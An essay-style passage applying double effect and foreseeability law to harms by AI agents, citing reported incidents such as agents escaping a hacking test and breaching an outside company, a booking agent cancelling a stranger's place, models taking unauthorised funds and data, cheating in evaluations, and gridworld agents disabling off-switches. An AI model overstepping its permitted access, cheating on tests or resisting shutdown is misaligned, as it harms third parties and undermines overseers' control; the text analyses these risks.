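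The philosopher Michael Bratman explained that the difference in intention affects what each bomber would do if circumstances changed. If the civilians were about to leave, the terror bomber would need to change the plan, and might bring the raid forward. The tactical bomber would have no reason to change the plan, and might be relieved. Similarly, a software agent that needs to cause a harm will look for another way if its first attempt fails, whereas an agent that causes the same harm as a side effect will not.

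In the medical pair, two doctors give a dying patient the same large dose of morphine. One wants to kill the patient, and the other wants to relieve pain but foresees that the drug will shorten the patient's life. Under the principle, the first act is wrong and the second may be permissible. However, the example rests on a factual mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites reviews of the medical evidence which find that opioids, given properly for pain, can't be expected to hasten death. Doctors and families who believe that such treatment shortens life may leave pain undertreated. More generally, one should check that a foreseen harm is really unavoidable before asking whether it is justified.

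### Problems with each condition

Whether an act is wrong in itself depends on how one describes it. Roughley points out in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that bodily movements by themselves are all morally neutral, so the first condition would exclude nothing if it applied to them. He takes it to apply to the act as the person intended it. The same problem arises with AI agents, which do everything by sending text to other programs. Using somebody else's password to enter a server is harmful, even though it can also be described as sending the server a harmless string of characters. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were guided by the description that includes the password.

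Blaise Pascal raised a famous objection to the second condition in the seventeenth century, when he accused the Jesuits of letting people make almost any act permissible by directing their intention elsewhere. A gentleman could accept a duel, for instance, by intending only to walk in a certain field and to defend himself if someone attacked him there. The natural reply is that an intention is part of a plan and can't be changed by describing it differently. If the gentleman would have stayed at home had his opponent been ill, then walking was not his purpose in going to the field.

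The contrast between intending a harm and "merely foreseeing" it also misses a subtler case, in which someone accepts a harm without intending it. Roughley gives the example of Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk and knows that she risks a terrible hangover. By choosing to drink, she accepts the hangover as part of a package rather than just predicting it, as she might predict rain. Similarly, the company in the data-loss example doesn't want any of the 200 yearly harms, but it has chosen a way of working that includes them.

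The third condition could refer to either what the person planned or what actually happened. Suppose the tactical bomber destroys the factory, and the enemy surrenders only out of grief over the civilian deaths. Read literally, the condition makes the raid impermissible because the deaths turned out to be the means to peace, though the same raid would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Roughley calls this absurd and concludes that the condition should concern the person's plan, in which case it adds little to the second. We can construct a similar case for software, in which a maintenance agent mistakenly overwrites a stranger's files and thereby frees the disk space it needs to finish its job. The harm helped the agent finish, but the agent did not use it as a means.

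Critics complain that the fourth condition is too vague to decide anything. It requires a good enough reason, and once someone explains what counts as good enough, that explanation, rather than the condition, seems to decide the case. The Catholic writer Peter Cataldo lists five factors to weigh: how bad the harm is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows from the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty is to prevent it. The list helps somewhat, but it doesn't show how to weigh one factor against another.

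Knobe's experiments suggest that people's moral judgments may also affect whether they call a harm intended or a side effect. A company that thinks its product is worthwhile will probably be quick to call the product's harms side effects.

### Closeness and Quinn's revision

The most discussed objection concerns the terror bomber, who is supposed to be the clearest case of harm as a means. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in 1981 that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. So their actual deaths are neither the bomber's end nor the means to it, and the principle appears to permit the act it was supposed to forbid.

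This is known as the problem of closeness, because the obvious reply is that the deaths are too close to the intended result to count as separate from it. A bomber has no way to make people in a city seem dead without killing them. But defenders of the principle have struggled to say how close is close enough. A surgeon who crushes a foetus's skull to save the mother could claim to intend only to change the skull's shape. Most traditional defenders reject that claim, yet they accept that a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb does not intend the foetus's death, even though it is just as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution has emerged.

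Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that the distinction should depend on how a person involves the victims, rather than on whether the person intended the harm itself. In what he called harmful direct agency, the person deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The terror bomber does this, because the plan works through the civilians' being dead or appearing to be. The tactical bomber's plan doesn't require involving the civilians, so the harm to them is indirect. Quinn held that harmful direct agency isn't always wrong, but that it takes a larger benefit to justify than indirect agency does.

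Quinn also distinguished two kinds of direct agency. In opportunistic agency, the person profits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, and would be worse off if they had never existed. In eliminative agency, the person removes victims who are in the way, and would be better off if they had never existed. Quinn thought opportunistic agency was harder to justify.

Quinn's revision also counts against acts that the original principle was meant to allow. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades uses his own body as a shield. If somebody else had pushed him, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. Risky surgery also works through what the surgeon does to the patient. A defender of Quinn can answer that the soldier and the patient agreed to be involved, and that the patient stands to gain. That answer doesn't work for killing in self-defence,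 but it suits the problem of AI agents, where the injured party is a stranger who has agreed to nothing.

### Is intention about the act or the person?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that double effect was wrong to make the permissibility of an act depend on the agent's intentions. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. In her view, it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what his intentions would be, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

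T. M. Scanlon developed a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and that intentions usually matter instead to how well the person reasoned. A man who visits a sick relative only in the hope of an inheritance does something permissible for a bad reason. Scanlon still condemned terror bombing, but because he thought breaking civilian morale is not the kind of military advantage that can justify killing civilians. Roughley also denies that intention has the special role the principle gives it. He would explain our reactions by how probable the person thought the harm was and what the person's attitude reveals.

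One reply to Thomson is that intentions can affect what happens later. A pilot who means to terrorise civilians may turn back to hit the survivors, so his intention is relevant to whether his commander should let him take off. But here the intention is relevant as evidence of further harm, which Thomson could accept without accepting double effect.

On a single act, I think Thomson and Scanlon have the better of the argument.

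A developer, however, decides which kind of reasoner to build and release into millions of situations that nobody has examined. That decision requires judging how the agent reasons, even if the judgement doesn't settle whether any particular act was permissible.

### Double effect in medicine and war

The U.S. Supreme Court used the idea in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). New York made it a crime to help someone commit suicide, but let patients refuse treatment that was keeping them alive. Three doctors and three gravely ill patients argued that this treated similar people differently, because some dying patients could hasten death by having a machine switched off, while others could not do so with prescribed drugs. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, and all nine justices supported the result.

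Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion relied on causation, since a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, and on intent. A doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to ease pain, while a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death. Rehnquist contrasted acting "because of" a result with acting "in spite of" it. He quoted another judge's example of General Eisenhower, who knew he was sending many soldiers to certain death in Normandy but whose purpose was to liberate Europe.

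The Court held only that a state may reasonably draw this line, not that it must. In a footnote, Rehnquist conceded that doctors' intentions will not differ in every case, but wrote that a state need not be omniscient to act on a reasonable distinction. Legislators could likewise adopt a general rule against AI agents using strangers' accounts or systems as a means to an end, without requiring proof of what each agent intended.

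Another footnote mentions double effect by name in defence of terminal sedation, in which doctors make a dying patient unconscious when nothing else relieves the suffering, usually without providing artificial food or water. Timothy Quill, one of the doctors who brought the case, and two colleagues argued that double effect would rule this practice out, because doctors withhold nutrition to hasten death. *The Double Life of Double Effect* (McIntyre, 2004) also questions the Court's reasoning, and separates the traditional ban on using harm as a means from other ways of claiming that a result was unintended. The patient's consent probably does more than the doctor's intention to explain why the practice is permitted.

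The laws of war come closer to the full principle. They forbid attacks aimed at civilians. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills more people than expected, or unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody.

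The Red Cross's statement of customary law includes rules that resemble Walzer's requirement. Armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise incidental harm, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it. They must move civilians under their control away from military targets as far as feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber never mention a duty to warn or remove anyone. The legal version is more demanding and more useful to someone writing instructions.

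### Who pays for a permitted harm

Even if the tactical bomber meets every condition, the family whose house stood next to the factory has still lost it, and the principle does not determine whether anyone should pay for a new one. The laws of war have much the same gap. A state that breaks them may owe compensation, but international law imposes no general duty to compensate civilians for harm from a lawful attack. Some armed forces make voluntary payments to express sympathy, without admitting liability.

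In private law, a person can be permitted to cause harm and still have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept a steamship tied to a dock during a violent storm and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that this was prudent seamanship, but it made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A developer could likewise have an excellent reason for running an agent and still owe money to the people it harms. Double effect can help people decide whether to run the agent, but they need another rule to determine who bears the loss.

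### An attempt to program the principle

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the conditions into a formal logic that a computer can check. The logic has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if the rules don't forbid it, if its net benefit is large enough, if the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and if no bad effect is a means to a good one. They express the requirement of net benefit as:

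Σ<sub>*y*</sub> [ Σ *μ*(effects the action starts, *y*) − Σ *μ*(effects the action ends, *y*) ] > *γ*

Here *μ* is the value of an effect at time *y*, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The outer sum runs from the moment after the action to a chosen time limit, and *γ* is the margin by which good must exceed bad. Ending a bad effect counts in an action's favour because subtracting a negative number raises the total.

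To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect would still happen. If it would not, the harm was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition far from perfect, but it was good enough for the two scenarios they simulated. In both, a trolley is heading towards two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push a person in front of it. Each death had a value of −1 and the margin was 0.5. Both actions passed the other tests, but pushing failed the means test because nothing would stop the trolley without the person pushed. Switching passed because the two would survive even if the side track were empty. Each simulation needed fewer than 40 statements and took about a second.

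The gym booking shows a weakness in this definition. If we remove the stranger from the description, Andrew is already third in the queue. A program that works out positions by counting the people ahead would therefore treat the good effect as independent of the stranger, and classify the stranger's removal from the queue as a side effect. The definition works for victims whose presence is useful, like the person on the footbridge (Quinn's "opportunistic" agency), but it can fail for victims who are in the way ("eliminative" agency).

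Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also left out a fifth condition of their own, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been. Their system also cannot handle uncertainty, so it could not assess an agent that does damage once in 50,000 tasks.

A more basic limit is that the program depends on knowing what an agent intends. They illustrate this with two self-driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. The act is the same, but only the other system complies with the principle. They consider compliance impossible to verify if only a system's inputs and outputs can be observed, and asking the system about its intentions means trusting it to report them honestly. Much of the difficulty with language models is of this kind. Counterfactual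 tests of behaviour partly address it.

Later work has done more to extend the logic than to solve this problem. The same research group then formalised self-sacrifice. Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel built HERA, a software library that lets a robot check a proposed action against several ethical principles, including double effect. Such systems need a list of actions, effects and values before they start, which an agent working on a live computer network does not have.

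### Can a machine make a wrong act permissible?

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) asks how these principles apply when people delegate decisions about harm to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Our moral framework depends on rights and duties, which these machines lack. This raises the peculiar possibility that an ordinarily impermissible act becomes permissible when a machine does it.

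The footbridge case shows how this could happen. Suppose that pushing someone in front of a trolley is wrong because of the attitude of treating a person as a tool. A robot with no attitudes could then push the person without doing wrong, and its owner could escape a moral prohibition by buying the robot. Few people would accept this. The better conclusion is that the wrong lies at least partly in what happens to the victims, who have a claim against being used for other people's purposes, whether or not the thing that uses them has a mind. Quinn's version fits this conclusion more easily than the traditional one, because it concerns the victims' role in the plan.

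Eggert also considers how to weigh the harm a machine might prevent against the value of putting wrongs right afterwards. Suppose human technicians would damage 300 strangers' data each year and the maintenance agent would damage 200, but only the technicians' victims could identify somebody who owed them a remedy. It would be perverse to prefer the technicians, and 100 more harms, just because there would be somebody to blame. But nobody has to make this choice if the company that saves money by using the agent can also compensate the agent's victims.

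### The three cases

The answers depend on whose conduct is in question. The table covers the agents in the two real incidents and the company in the data-loss example.

| Condition | Hugging Face breach | Gym booking | Data-loss example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act not wrong in itself | Fails | Doubtful | Met |
| Harm not intended | Fails for the break-in; disputed for the damage | Fails if the aim was to move Andrew up | Met |
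| Harm not a means | Same as above | Same as above | Met |
| Good is proportionate | Fails | Fails | Depends on the safeguards |

A defender of the Hugging Face agents could use Bennett's argument. The agents needed information, and Hugging Face's repair bill did not help them get it. If its security had somehow been intact the next morning, their plan would have worked just as well. On the strict reading, the damage was a side effect. Quinn's revision avoids this result if we extend it from people to their property, because the agents deliberately used Hugging Face's systems for their own purpose and that use caused the damage.

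This conclusion does not require malice. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the incident if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals. The terror bomber may also lack malice and sincerely want peace. In any case, the agents' actions fail the proportionality condition, since a better test score obtained by cheating could hardly justify breaking into another company.

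OpenAI's own position is different. The company passes the first three conditions fairly comfortably, because measuring how well a model can attack software is a legitimate aim, and it neither wanted the breach nor gained by it. It has more difficulty with proportionality and, above all, with Walzer's requirement to accept some sacrifice. OpenAI made the kind of sacrifice Walzer had in mind only after the incident, when it announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". When it restarted the tests on 7 July, it had already seen agents attack its internal systems, and slowing its research then would have been a modest sacrifice.

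In the gym booking, closeness is hardly a problem if the agent removed the stranger to move Andrew up, but there is more doubt if it was only testing whether the cancellation would work. The answer is the same on Quinn's account, because in both cases the agent used the stranger's booking for its own purposes. The agent would also have failed Aquinas's test of moderation, because it did more than its goal required. Andrew gained one place, but the person at the head of the queue lost theirs altogether.

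The case matters even though both the good and the harm were tiny, because Axios warns that billions of agents could soon be acting for people. If each may push a stranger aside whenever its user gains slightly more than the stranger loses, queues will soon stop working. A ban on harm as a means is useful because agents don't have to compare those gains and losses every time.

The maintenance company meets the first three conditions, because the damage contributes nothing to its work. The damage costs strangers an average of four cents a task. If clients valued each task at one dollar, the yearly benefit would be $10 million, 25 times the harm. On a simple comparison of totals, the company could justify running the agent without safeguards.

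There are two reasons not to stop at the favourable total. The clients receive the benefit while 200 strangers each lose $2,000, and Walzer's requirement applies even when the total is favourable. Safeguard A costs $1,250 for each harm it prevents, less than the $2,000 loss, so a company that refused to buy it could hardly claim to be minimising harm. Safeguard B costs $6,000 for each further harm it prevents. The principle requires the company to accept some cost for the strangers' sake but doesn't specify how much, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it must buy B. A test of reasonable care that compares the cost of a safeguard with the losses it prevents gives a more definite answer.

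### What developers would have to do

A developer that took double effect seriously would train its agents not to use harm as a means. It could test them on pairs of tasks where the same harm is possible in both but helps the agent in only one. In one version, deleting another customer's files would free space that the agent needs. In the other, the agent has plenty of space but could delete the files by accident with a careless command. An agent that deletes the files much more often in the first version is using harm as a means. Equal rates would suggest carelessness, which calls for a different remedy.

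Pascal's objection suggests that an agent trained only to avoid *intending* harm may become good at describing its actions innocently. Following Quinn, the developer could instead train it not to use the accounts, data or systems of people who haven't agreed to their use. The developer can then check the logs to see whether it complied, without having to infer its intentions. The rule would need exceptions, for example for a security agent that blocks an attacker's account, and on Quinn's view these need an especially strong justification.

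Human approval is one way to control exceptions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. This would have given Andrew a chance to stop the cancellation. But he could also have approved it, and he can't consent on the stranger's behalf. To prevent harms to third parties, the developer would have to block some actions even when the user approves them.

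Proportionality would require the developer to record, before any harm occurs, how it weighed the expected benefit against the risk. Under the laws of war, proportionality depends on what a commander expected when ordering the attack, and a written assessment is much better evidence of this than recollection. Before a test such as ExploitGym, the record could state what the developer hoped to learn, which outsiders the agents might harm, how likely that was, and who decided that the benefit was worth the risk. It should cover the whole programme of tests or tasks, because a risk that looks negligible in one run may be serious over thousands. The developer would also need to revisit the assessment when new evidence appeared, as it did at OpenAI on 27 June.

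The developer would also have to look for less harmful options, both in its own plans and in its agents' behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a flaw in the package server. Installing the packages in advance and disconnecting the server might have closed that route, though it would have made the test less convenient. The gym agent could have looked for another class, or told Andrew that he would have to wait. Agents will rarely choose such options if their training rewards only finished tasks, so the developer would have to reward them for stopping and reporting that the only remaining way to finish the task would harm someone else.

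## What developers can foresee about the harm their agents cause

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated harm of that kind, even if the defendant never thought of it. What the defendant knew also matters, so a harm that would surprise a user may be foreseeable to a developer that has read thousands of its agents' transcripts.

Most fault rules depend on foreseeability. Negligence requires it because nobody can guard against a danger that no reasonable person would think of. Recklessness and knowledge also require actual awareness. The reasons for these requirements are partly fairness and partly practicality. Making people pay for harm they could not anticipate won't lead them to take precautions against it, although it may lead them to do less of whatever caused it.

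Some no-fault rules also require that the harm was foreseeable. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into the ground and polluted a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable for a kind of damage that nobody could have foreseen when the spills occurred, even though the rule did not require carelessness. American claims about a product's design often depend on whether the maker could have reduced its foreseeable risks. A developer that could not have foreseen a harm can therefore defend against many claims on that ground, even under California's AB 316.

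### The kind of harm and the particular event

The defendant has to foresee the kind of harm, but not how it will happen or how large it will be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in a street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords found the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp.

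The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result a year later in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. Lawyers have struggled to reconcile the two decisions ever since.

Whether harm was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted the Hugging Face breach down to the message board, the choice of victim and the agents' interest in the scorer, but anybody could have predicted that an AI agent would cause trouble. A court would probably choose a description in between, such as agents escaping from a hacking test and entering an outsider's systems. For the gym booking, a suitable description might be that an agent takes something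 scarce from a stranger because its user wants it. Andrew may never have imagined that, but a developer that studies how its agents pursue goals has less excuse for not foreseeing it.

Companies that run agents at scale can also foresee harm statistically. In the data-loss example, if each task carries the same independent risk, the yearly number of harms will be between about 172 and 228 in 95 years out of 100. The company can budget for these losses. Not knowing who the victims will be is no defence to a negligence claim, just as a driver is not excused by not knowing which pedestrian was about to cross.

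### What developers knew before July 2026

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control. They had evidently thought about the danger, but in terms too general to settle much in court.

METR published more specific findings about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 19 May 2026, less than two months before the breach. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, in which a model disregards instructions or does something its developer would not have wanted. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission, but could not make them robust. Of the agents' successes at hard tasks,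 16% involved cheating. Since OpenAI took part in the study, it would struggle to argue that nobody there had considered the possibility.

Ordinary users had been noticing similar behaviour. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which found 698 incidents of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Reports rose 4.9-fold over those months. People are more likely to share strange behaviour than dull behaviour, and more of them were using agents, so neither figure measures how often agents behave this way, but both make it harder to call such behaviour unheard of.

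*OpenAI Models Escaped a Cyber Test and Breached Major AI Platform* (2026) counts among the warning signs a finding in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. The article also cites an OpenAI safety report about a model that published its results outside the company after being told to post them only internally. That report came out on 20 July, a week after the breach ended, so it could not have warned anyone outside OpenAI. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI's staff already knew of the events it describes, as they knew by late June that agents were attacking the company's internal systems.

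### The incidents disclosed since

Most of the public record dates from after the breach. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. The cases ranged from January to 6 October, with most in May or June. In one June case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model collected 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission from a government website that OpenAI did not name. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In both cases, the model's written reasoning included questions about whether the action was ethical or permitted before the model went ahead.

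In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

In October, OpenAI disclosed four cases from June, but it had not learned of three of them until August or September, so those three do not show what it knew in July. However, a court can also ask what the company would have known if it had monitored its agents properly, because otherwise a developer could keep harms unforeseeable by not looking for them.

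OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had not disclosed the edits because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That may be a fair reason not to publish every incident, but it could count against the company in a later lawsuit, because calling an incident similar to earlier ones partly concedes that the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

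Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites than the public knew about. Some of the activity apparently involved Vanderbilt University, where agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read. Exposing the key presumably did not help the agents, which would make it a true side effect.

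On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth, from January. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, of which the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a misleading rate, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little chance of harming an outsider in them.

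Anthropic thought the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other problems. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

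The tasks in the October report matter more to foreseeability than the damage does. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, explains that they included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it usually worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Something similar happened at the gym. A developer that has published such a report can't easily treat the next case of persistence as a surprise, even on a different kind of website.

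ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies also identified two recurring causes: minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and tasks so difficult that agents resorted to cheating. A developer can check for either problem before starting a test.

### How often agents misbehave in tests

The incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often three Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine an agent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions during coding when testers had written the start of the model's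 response. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds results from an exercise in which British testers had deliberately left internet access on.

| What testers counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside credentials or files in a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
| The same | Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| The same | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
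| Destructive actions during coding | Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| The same | Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |

The drop from 39% to about 3% is large. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that the newer model escapes less often in controlled tests. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% probably means little. The British figure is imprecise because it comes from only 43 runs. If they were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

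None of these figures estimates how often agents harm people in ordinary use, because the testers created situations in which misbehaviour was easy or tempting. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* also reports that, in Anthropic's routine monitoring, the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, or single outputs. If we treat each task as one completion, a rate just under 0.01% would still allow almost 1,000 incidents in 10 million tasks. That is about five times as many as in the data-loss example, where the maintenance agent causes damage in 0.002% of its tasks.

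The rates may also be too low if the models recognised the tests. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibilities that awareness of testing is more common than the company believes, that behaviour changes suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts.

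METR's review of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), deals with a more serious danger, catastrophic harm from misaligned models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change.

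These doubts do little to help a developer argue that a harm was unforeseeable. If the developer has described a danger in writing and tests cannot rule it out, a reasonable person would still expect it. A low measured rate doesn't make a harm unforeseeable either, though it affects how much care is reasonable.

### Why an incomplete objective causes side effects

An agent's training and instructions reward some results and omit others. Dario Amodei and colleagues explained in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an objective covering only one aspect of an environment gives an agent no reason to protect the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

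Suppose an agent shares a 100-gigabyte disk with another firm. It uses *f* gigabytes for temporary files and leaves *n* for the firm, so *f* + *n* = 100. The agent's reward is √*f*, so more space always helps, but each extra gigabyte helps less than the one before. With 50 gigabytes the reward is about 7.1, and with 100 it is 10. The agent therefore takes the whole disk, and the firm's website goes down. This harm is incidental, because *n* doesn't appear in the agent's objective.

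If the objective were √*f* + √*n*, the agent would do best by splitting the disk equally. If it were √*f* + 0.1√*n*, the agent would leave the neighbour only about one gigabyte, so including the neighbour is not enough if the weight is too small. To set the weight correctly, the designer has to know how much the neighbour's space matters, and the same is true of everything else the agent might affect.

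Language-model agents don't calculate square roots before they act, and they learn a good deal about other people's interests from their training text, but training can still reward the wrong behavior. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct despite how the model had obtained the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's agents were probably rewarded for undetected cheating in earlier training, which made them more likely to cheat. Graders can also misbehave, as in OpenAI's October incident, when the model doing the grading tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

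### Attainable utility preservation, 2018 to 2020

Since nobody can list every possible side effect, some researchers tried to penalise side effects in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. An agent that breaks a vase, for instance, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

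Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and compares this with how well it could achieve them if it did nothing. The penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

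PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> | *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅) |

Here *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the most reward the agent could expect in future if it pursued auxiliary goal *i*, with later rewards counting for slightly less, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises its task reward *R* minus a share of the penalty:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

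SCALE, the total of the *Q* values if the agent does nothing, keeps the result from depending on the units. The designer chooses *λ* to set how cautious the agent will be.

Suppose the agent on the shared disk can either delete its neighbour's files or compress its own. Its auxiliary goals are reading old backups and storing new data. SCALE is 10 + 10 = 20, and *λ* is 0.6.

| Action | Task reward | *Q* for reading backups | *Q* for storing data | Penalty | Final reward |
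|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the neighbour's files | 1.0 | 2 | 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 1.0 − 0.6 × 10/20 = 0.70 |
| Compress its own files | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 − 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.87 |

The penalty leads the agent to compress its own files instead of deleting the others, though it would go back to deleting if *λ* were below about 0.22. Deletion is also penalized for adding two points to the ability to store data. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which lets it keep more of its abilities.

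The comparison used to measure an agent's side effects also matters. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If it compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, the intact vase keeps counting as a change, and the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to put the vase back.

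Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid-based worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it could not be recovered, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. A version of the method that could plan ahead got the best result in all five worlds, even though its auxiliary goals were random, but a version that learned without planning still disabled the off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then found that a single random auxiliary goal could prevent many side effects in larger simulated worlds, with modest overhead.

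The method would have gaps in the present cases because it preserves the *agent's* abilities, not the stranger's. Taking somebody off a gym waiting list barely affects what the agent can do later, so the penalty might be close to zero. Stealing credentials would increase the agent's abilities and bring a larger penalty, but leaving another person's key in a public log might not. The agent also needs reliable estimates for every action, which are hard to get when an action can be any message to any website. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to the formula for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

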